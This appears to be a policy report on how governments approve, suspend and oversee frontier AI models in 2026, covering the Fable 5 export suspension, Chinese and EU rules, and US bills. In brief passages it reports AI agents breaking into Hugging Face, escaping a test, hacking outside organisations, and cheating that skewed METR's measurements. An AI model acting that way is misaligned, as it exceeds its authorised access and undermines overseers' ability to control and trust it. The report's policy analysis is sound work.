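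In return, Anthropic committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models, according to a 26 June letter from Lutnick reported in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter did not elaborate. The word "releases" could matter more than the rest, but it is unclear from the letter whether it gives officials any say over when Anthropic launches a model. By 30 June the terms included proactively detecting and fixing security risks, according to DW, which cited a letter seen by Reuters.

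Anthropic has published its own, more detailed list of commitments. The company will give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for government tests. It has also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in the Amazon report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8.

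### How an export rule became a ban

Export controls normally keep particular goods from particular countries or buyers. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent "is informed" letters, the type it sent Anthropic, to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A chip company that receives one can stop the shipments it covers and keep selling to everyone else.

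Under US export law, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country can count as an export, called a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a French student in Boston as well as one in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests arrived. Even a check that stopped 99.9 percent of foreign nationals would have let 50,000 through if 50 million had tried to use Fable 5. Each of those 50,000 could have put Anthropic in breach of export law, so the only safe way to comply was to refuse everyone.

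Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government knew this would happen and wanted to keep Fable 5 from Americans too. The letter doesn't prove that, but the government at least accepted the result, since it kept the controls in place for 18 days while Americans had no access to the model.

It isn't clear that export law covers the use of a model from abroad. A user in Paris who asks Fable 5 a question receives text, while the weights stay on the company's servers. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it unsettled whether the company has exported anything. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) similarly argues that Lutnick applied laws about transfers of sensitive technology to the mere use of a model.

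On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a significant new use of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Anthropic cooperated with the government instead of suing. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, did sue, according to Mondaq.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as inventories that officials can track by serial number. This is partly right for a hosted model. Anthropic's servers were an effective chokepoint, and the company had cut off access worldwide by midnight, but it had no way to cut off only some people.

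### The case for the suspension, and the case against

The government's worry was reasonable. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users, and within three days of the launch officials knew of a way to bypass the safeguards.

An unnamed official gave Axios a fuller explanation, which Transformer relayed. The official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which could happen within weeks. This is one anonymous account. The dates fit it, though that could be a coincidence. The June executive order gave agencies 30 days, until 2 July, to start prioritising the defence of government systems, and Lutnick lifted the controls two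 days before that deadline.

Anthropic says the reported technique exposed nothing unique to its strongest models. In its tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. If so, the suspension did little to keep this particular ability from attackers, who could use another model.

Anthropic also says that the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the suspension and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original order would be harder to defend. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, and the company had a strong incentive to play down the problem.

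An official could accept all of Anthropic's findings and still want Fable 5 withdrawn, because a harmless bypass suggests that worse ones may exist. Anthropic also expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of cyber abilities at once. This is the best argument for the suspension, but it applies to the whole industry. Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that making a narrow jailbreak the standard for every company would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models, but Lutnick's letter applied that standard only to Anthropic.

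Critics suspected that politics played a part. The government had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military use of its models, and the two were in court over it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, described the directive as a "standardless export letter" based on contested technical facts and personality conflicts.

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026). A review would have meant that officials outside the Commerce Department looked at the evidence before hundreds of millions of people lost access, though it would not have proved good faith.

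### GPT-5.6 and "voluntary" review

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public more slowly that summer because the government had asked it to start with a few trusted partners. OpenAI's system card confirms the request. Mondaq, with the caveat "if accurate", cites press reports that officials wanted to limit access to approved organisations while they examined security concerns. The system card doesn't establish how much control officials had over individual customers' access.

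De Mooy, a consultant on AI policy, writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the restricted stage lasted two weeks. She found no legal basis for the government's informal process, only pressure. She thinks the developers probably judged that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

This is why critics see the voluntary review as de facto licensing, in which developers need permission in practice though no law requires it. A developer may refuse to let officials see its model, but it knows that the Commerce Department can send an export letter to a single company, without warning and with immediate effect. The June suspension lasted 18 days, less than the 30 days a review can take, but it was much worse for a developer because a suspension cuts off customers who have already built the model into their work. A company can also schedule a review before launch,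 whereas Anthropic had no defined path to getting Fable 5 back.

Anthropic had cooperated with the government's tests before launch but, if the unnamed official is right, refused a request to wait. The June order provides for government access to models but does not mention delaying their release. Its disclaimer of mandatory preclearance did not prevent Lutnick from acting under export law.

"De facto licensing" fairly describes the pressure but overstates the system's usefulness to developers. A pharmaceutical company that gets FDA approval can legally sell its drug, and the agency needs grounds to withdraw the approval. A developer that completes the voluntary AI review receives no licence, and the Commerce Department could still send it an export letter the following week.

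### A review with secret rules

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the review. When that period ended in early August, the White House said it would keep the framework secret. De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review models with advanced cyber abilities before release, but she objects that outsiders cannot tell whether the review follows rules or depends on a company's relations with the White House.

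| Test of a fair process | Voluntary review | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None; the threshold is classified | A broad legal standard, with no technical threshold |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days of access, but no rule for what follows | No defined path to reinstatement |
| Written reasons | No published duty to give them | Legal grounds, but no specific security concern |
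| Appeal | No enforceable rights under the order | Anthropic did not sue; one customer did |
| Equal treatment | Outsiders cannot check | Applied to one company |

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer that knew them could train its model to do badly. That reason doesn't apply to the rules on which models need testing. De Mooy points out that US export rules have long included public limits for encryption and computer hardware, such as the length of an encryption key, so a company could work out for itself whether the rules applied, while the government kept its methods of assessment classified. She suggests a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or ability, with closer tests for models above it.

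De Mooy also wants release to be the default when the review period ends, unless officials name a legal power to continue and explain why they are using it. An understaffed agency could then let a product through by missing its deadline, as could happen under the 1938 drug law. Thirty days is also very little time, given the trouble METR had measuring GPT-5.6 Sol. But without a firm end date, officials could hold up a model for months and never have to refuse it.

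The list of organisations that get early access has received less attention than the tests. De Mooy says it had roughly 100 members in early August and that nobody has published the criteria for joining. A security company that can search for flaws with the strongest model has an advantage over one that can't, so whoever chooses the members also helps some businesses against their competitors. Universities and small firms probably lack the standing to negotiate a place.

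Outsiders may also now be learning less about the results. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments, according to De Mooy.

As a partial remedy for the lack of criteria, Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale measures how far a jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attack then needs, and how easily other people could find the technique. The Amazon bypass would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. The government would still have to decide what score justifies a suspension, and it would be unwise to let the companies alone design the scale that officials use to judge them.

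Anthropic said in its 12 June statement that the government should have the power to block models under a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Bills in Congress would supply some of the missing rules, but the administration pursued a lighter approach through the autumn.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use for risks such as hacking and biological or chemical threats. They also agreed to set up internal teams to check those controls, and to accept audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Trump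 called the principles "morally binding", but none of the reported commitments lets an official block a model's release.

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials who coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three others, including the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to AFP's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026).

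Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work. That period ends on about 12 February 2027. The Force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. According to press accounts of the charter in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force will consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get past safeguards.

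Clayton said on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. He was discussing 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had submitted through the State Department's website during testing. He said officials immediately told the company to help those affected fix their systems and to prevent a repeat.

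Unlike a police officer, though, the Force has no laws to enforce, only a voluntary accord. Trump did not say in his announcement what authority the group would have, and nothing released by early October gave it a role in enforcing the companies' promises, as El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* noted.

At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they would introduce the promised controls, all by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have independent board committees meet by that date to review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026)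 quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which creates a conflict of interest. Boeing's certification work for the FAA posed a similar conflict, but the FAA could take that work back. Under the accord, the government cannot penalize an AI company that misses its deadline or ignores its auditor, though the Commerce Department could still send another export letter.

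## What do other governments and the American states require before release?

China requires companies to test their public AI services and file them with a regulator, which is closer to approval regulation than the voluntary American review. But its tests mostly check the content of a model's answers and reveal little about its capabilities. The European Union has no approval step for general-purpose models, though it has had the power to restrict them since August 2026. Britain tests models only when developers agree, and the American states mainly require developers to publish information.

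### How a Chinese AI service gets its filing number

A company that offers generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) to the Chinese public must file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people. That condition is broad enough to cover almost any public chatbot.

If a company's product only calls a model that someone else has already filed, the company registers with the regulator's local office, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information*. A company with its own model must complete the full filing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "dual filing" because the company files the generative AI service with the provincial regulator and its algorithms with the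 central one.

The filing requires a safety assessment. A technical document set the first detailed standard for this assessment in 2024, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. A national standard based on that document took effect on 1 November 2025. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

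The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system or harming the national image. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The rest are violations of other people's rights, wrong or useless answers in sensitive fields such as medicine, and commercial violations such as copyright infringement.

The assessment begins with the training data. A company may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample is illegal or "unhealthy". The company then filters the data, and reviewers check at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, of which at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

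Next, the company tests the model with three banks of questions.

| What the test checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum number of questions used | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
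| Whether it answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The third test prevents a company from passing by making its model refuse every awkward question. The question bank must include questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups that the model is supposed to answer.

The company also keeps a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords, which it updates weekly, and it updates the question banks monthly. After an important change to the model, the company has to reassess the service itself, which makes this a light rule for unapproved variants.

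Once the service is running, the company must prominently display the model's name and filing number. Users and app stores can therefore see whether a product claims to have been through the process.

In China, a provider must also assess the safety of a chatbot that imitates a human companion, and report to the provincial regulator, before launching it. The provider must do both again when the chatbot reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Few approval systems have this second check, which is useful because some problems may go unnoticed until a product has many users.

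### Tests of content

CSET observes in its introduction to the 2024 document *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* that some of the risks, such as bias and the disclosure of personal information, are widely recognised in other countries, while others, such as how to answer questions about Chinese politics and history, are specific to China's censored internet.

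None of the 31 risks in the current standard mentions cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that escapes its developer's control. The entries on national security and terrorism could cover some dangerous answers. But this kind of question bank doesn't measure how well a model can break into computers, so a model with the hacking ability of Mythos 5 could pass all three tests.

The pass marks also suit offensive content better than dangerous help. A model that gives unacceptable answers to one in ten difficult questions may embarrass its company, but most users will never see those answers. Someone looking for help with a weapon can keep asking. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 65 percent of the time.

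The filing covers services for the public, so it also leaves out training and internal tests, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Does China enforce the filing rule?

The number of filed services rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025) in China Daily, and to 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026 companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice published on 20 November. Companies completed 133 of the filings in September and October.

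The process is fast compared with drug approval. Officials in Beijing said they had cut the average filing time there to two months, partly by giving companies individual guidance (GMT8 Press, *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*, 2026).

The CAC's notice counts only completed filings. It does not include how many companies failed the assessment or gave up, so it is impossible to tell whether the regulator refuses many services or mostly helps companies comply.

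The record of enforcement against unfiled services is also unclear. In the first phase of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The number of products is more than six times the number of services and applications that companies had filed or registered by October. But the summary doesn't separate products that had no filing from those that broke other rules, and a "product" could be a small app with hardly any users.

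The campaign at least shows that the Chinese authorities look for violations on a large scale, unlike the American officials who police e-cigarettes. But CSET doubts that the Chinese authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, because the country's AI companies compete fiercely and release new versions quickly.

### Permission to send a model abroad

On 16 October 2026 China proposed a second kind of control, based partly on how capable a model is. Its ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft list of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Companies would need a licence to export 17 of the AI technologies and could not export the other six, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

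A model's core technology, including its weights, would need a licence if the model meets any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026):

- at least 10^26 operations in training, the same number as in California's law;
- at least two trillion parameters, a measure of the model's size;
- a place among the world's top ten in performance, amount of use, safety or some other measure.

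ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above the second threshold in October and none above the first. The third is much vaguer, because the draft doesn't name a ranking body and rankings often disagree. A company might not know that its model needed a licence until someone published a new ranking.

China's commerce ministry said it was worried that criminals or other hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure, the defence industry and government systems, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The American government's worries about Fable 5 are similar. ChinaTalk also sees an economic purpose in the rules, which would protect Chinese companies' intellectual property.

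The draft's proposed controls apply when the technology itself goes abroad, for example when a company licenses the weights to a foreign customer or installs a covered model on servers overseas. They don't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website or an API, because those users receive a service. The American order, by contrast, covered foreigners who used Fable 5 online.

Chinese developers often publish their weights, so the rules on open release may matter most. The ministry has promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, such as automatic licences. An automatic licence is closer to registration than to approval, although officials would learn what companies were releasing. The draft also does not cover technology that is already public, which ChinaTalk points out gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules become final.

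The list was still a draft in mid-November, but the announcement's registration requirement took effect on 16 October. Until the final list comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including exports already under way. Jincheng Tongda & Neal stress that registering is different from getting a licence.

News reports blurred this distinction within a week. On 22 October a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese developers, had completed registration and the procedures for open-sourcing their models and authorising their use overseas. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this an approval. Exame's *DeepSeek e MiniMax concluem registro para exportar IA* (2026) noted that the account named no model versions, destination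 countries or permits. People outside China were already using DeepSeek's models, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The announcement shows that the two companies completed the new procedure quickly, but it is poor evidence that officials examined their models.

### The European Union: release first, questions later

A developer doesn't need permission to release a general-purpose model in the European Union. Under the AI Act, the developer must write technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

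Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also notify the Commission of such a model, test it (including by attacking it), assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt them, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The risks they must consider include cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains. The European list is therefore much closer than the Chinese one to researchers' concerns about frontier models.

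A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it.

These duties began in August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

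In the terms used for other products, this is a disclosure duty combined with a recall power, so the Commission's silence means yes.

The Commission's AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, says he saw the process first-hand.

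Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One asked about security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor their models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, and a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office may conduct its own evaluation of the model.

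The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations during the summer, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The office had already found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies to the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the agents were being tested at the time, while much of EU product law covers products that companies put on the market. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

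Accounts of these cases up to early December describe requests for information, but no fines and no models removed from sale. The Commission is building secure test environments so it doesn't have to rely on developers' own results, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the environments are ready, it may have trouble using its power to evaluate the most advanced models. Its threat of fines is more believable, since it fined Google €890 million in July under a different digital law.

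The EU does plan checks before sale for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The maker will have to complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. As with the CE mark, only some assessments need an outside body. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate.

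Oddly, a small company that sells a tool for sorting job applications will have to complete an assessment before selling it, but the developer of the powerful model inside the tool can release the model without one. This has some logic, because the harm from a hiring tool is specific enough to test for. But the Commission itself says the most advanced models create risks "on an entirely new scale".

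### India and Britain

In March 2024 India's government issued an advisory asking companies to get its permission before offering untested AI models to the public, but it soon revised the advisory and dropped that demand. The original advisory did not set out tests that a model would have to pass, so officials would have had little evidence to base a decision on, and companies would not have known how to satisfy them.

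The United Kingdom's government tests some new models before release but has no power to block them. Its AI Security Institute does the testing when developers agree to provide their models, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. The institute can tell a developer about a dangerous flaw, and the developer may well fix it. But a developer can decline to take part, or release the model despite a bad result.

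One advantage of voluntary testing over India's approach is that the institute's staff gain experience with the newest models, which they would need if Parliament ever made approval compulsory. But the staff have a reason to avoid offending developers, because they depend on them for access.

### Three American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier-model laws that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a developer's account of how it will assess and manage its models' risks, while incident reports are made after something has gone wrong.

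Most of the information available under these laws before a model's release therefore comes from its developer. Examples include California's transparency reports and the ownership statements that New York will require from January 2027. Illinois's law, which the governor signed in July 2026, follows California's approach.

California trusts companies to design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and lets public bodies check their claims. Ziosi (2026) calls this approach "trust but verify" in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The main argument for it is that nobody yet knows enough to write good detailed rules, and disclosure produces evidence in the meantime. Governments may be stuck with rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

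That argument is strongest if the evidence leads to action. Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model often attacks computers it has no permission to access. The developer reports this accurately, explains why it considers the risk acceptable, and releases the model. Disclosure has worked as intended, and customers, journalists and legislators know about the danger, but the developer did not have to persuade any official before the launch.

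A company can release a model despite a critical outside audit unless the law makes release depend on the auditor's findings. An auditor can still find that the company ignored its own safety framework or left a bad result out of its report. This makes disclosure more reliable, and the prospect of a critical audit may make a company more careful. But a company could also pass an audit by faithfully following a weak framework.

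### Who can say no?

| Place and product | What has to happen before release | Who can say no, and when |
|---|---|---|
| China: public AI services | A safety assessment and filing, or local registration for apps that use a filed model | The internet regulator, during filing; the authorities also act against products already online |
| China: listed AI technology sent abroad | Registration now; a licence if the draft becomes law | Officials, before export, once licensing begins |
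| EU: general-purpose models | Documentation; for the most advanced models, also testing, risk assessment and notification | The Commission can restrict a model, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its decision |
| EU: high-risk AI systems | A conformity assessment, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The maker, or an outside body where the law requires one, before sale |
| India | No government permission, since the revision of the 2024 advisory | The developer |
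| United Kingdom | Government testing, if the developer agrees | The developer |
| California | A transparency report, by the time of deployment | The developer |
| New York, from January 2027 | A statement about the company and its owners | The developer, once it has filed |
| Illinois | Disclosure under a law similar to California's | The developer |

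## Who has proposed a legal approval body for AI, and what are the objections?

Under the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a developer can release a new model without persuading any official that it is safe. By December 2026, members of Congress had written several bills that would let the federal government stop a dangerous model. The bills differ on who should hold that power, and on whether the developer must prove a model safe or the government must prove it unsafe.

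### From "an FDA for algorithms" to company charters

The lawyer Andrew Tutt called for "an FDA for algorithms" in a 2017 law review article. He wanted a federal agency to keep some algorithms off the market until trials had shown they were safe and effective. In 2023, Markus Anderljung and colleagues included licensing among their options for regulating frontier models.

That year, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed a licensing framework. The text from Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a licence from an independent oversight body, a company would need programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions concern how a company works more than how a particular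 model behaves. A year later, *Certified Safe* proposed that a regulator judge the model itself, before large-scale training and again before deployment.

Hawley and Blumenthal made another proposal in 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, or pay steep daily fines, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would also draw up a plan for permanent federal oversight.

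In October 2026, Representative Pramila Jayapal released her National AI Charter Act, a framework rather than a bill, which would require approval for both AI companies and models. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) explains, Congress would have to approve any AI company valued at $1 billion or more before it could do business, and a new authority would charter smaller ones. Companies would have to renew their charters every ten years, and high-risk systems would have to be proven safe in isolated government test facilities before release. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear which businesses would need a charter.

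### What Anthropic wants

Anthropic drafted its own bill after the government's order forced its models offline in June. Politico revealed in October that the company had been showing the draft to lawmakers, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The bill would require developers to test their frontier models, let independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department review them, and publish the test findings. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

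An evaluator who found a qualifying risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. A risk would qualify only if it was foreseeable and imminent and could cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other department or official could suspend a model.

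The rules in the policy framework behind the draft apply only to developers of very large models whose annual revenue from AI is above $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The law firm notes that none of the incidents AI companies had recently disclosed caused damage on the scale the draft requires. A judge could still act on a risk that has never come about, but would have no earlier disaster to compare it with.

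The government would have struggled to meet this standard in June, when its main evidence was a narrow way around Fable 5's safeguards. Such a rule would benefit Anthropic, although it would also protect the company's competitors. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a broader outline on 30 November. He proposed risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses one internally, and independent tests, with the government able to block unsafe models. Evaluators inside each company would have "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. He also suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. His outline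 is closer to approval than the October draft because companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that three of the bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It is the proposal closest to drug approval, because a developer would need the government's permission before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the models.

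The SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, and was still a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company's own staff or its customers could use it. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and emergency powers for cases of "serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

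The draft would also regulate AI development more closely than the other two. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, could limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let it ban fully automated AI research. They mainly criticise the timetable. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. If the bill became law in June 2027, most of its requirements would not apply to companies until December 2028.

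Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July for developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, the bill requires them to publish a report on each new frontier model and to report critical safety incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A Commerce Department official would license the organisations that check the largest developers. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called it "a visibility bill at heart", though the bill included an emergency power.

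Trahan outlined a revised version in November, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. It has no binding federal safety standards. The government could still block a dangerous model, but a developer would have trouble knowing in advance how safe a model has to be.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. The bill would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to give the agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial modification, so unlike many approval rules, the bill directly addresses unapproved variants. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations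 before release, according to MeriTalk. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

Other lawmakers would not require approval but would let the government shut models down. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident and fine a company $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

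But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill counts only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others. It therefore probably wouldn't cover an accident like the one that came just before it, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used an unreleased model.

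| Proposal | Who tests | Condition for release | Who can stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval | The government | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Meeting federal safety standards | The commerce secretary | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Publishing information; no binding safety standard | The government | Outline published; the July version is in a House committee |
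| American AI Security Act | NSA | Carrying out the NSA's recommendations, unless the review is late | The NSA, in effect, until the deadline | In House committees |
| AI Kill Switch Act | No government test before release | Keeping the ability to shut the system down | The Department of Homeland Security, after an incident | In a House committee |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators whom the developer may pay | Testing and publishing the findings | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |

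In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. In September, they were considering provisions that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks and would let the government block unsafe models. They had not published the bill's text and were still arguing over who would run the tests, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

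### Who has to prove what?

Suppose experts examine a new model and think there is a one in ten chance that criminals could use it to shut down a power grid. Under MONITOR, the regulator could refuse approval because the developer had not shown that the model was safe. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to convince a judge that the danger was foreseeable and imminent. A one in ten chance might not be enough, so the model could stay on sale.

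The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor, as it often is in tests of frontier models. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. Results like these would make it hard for a developer to prove that a model is safe, or for a government lawyer to prove that it is dangerous.

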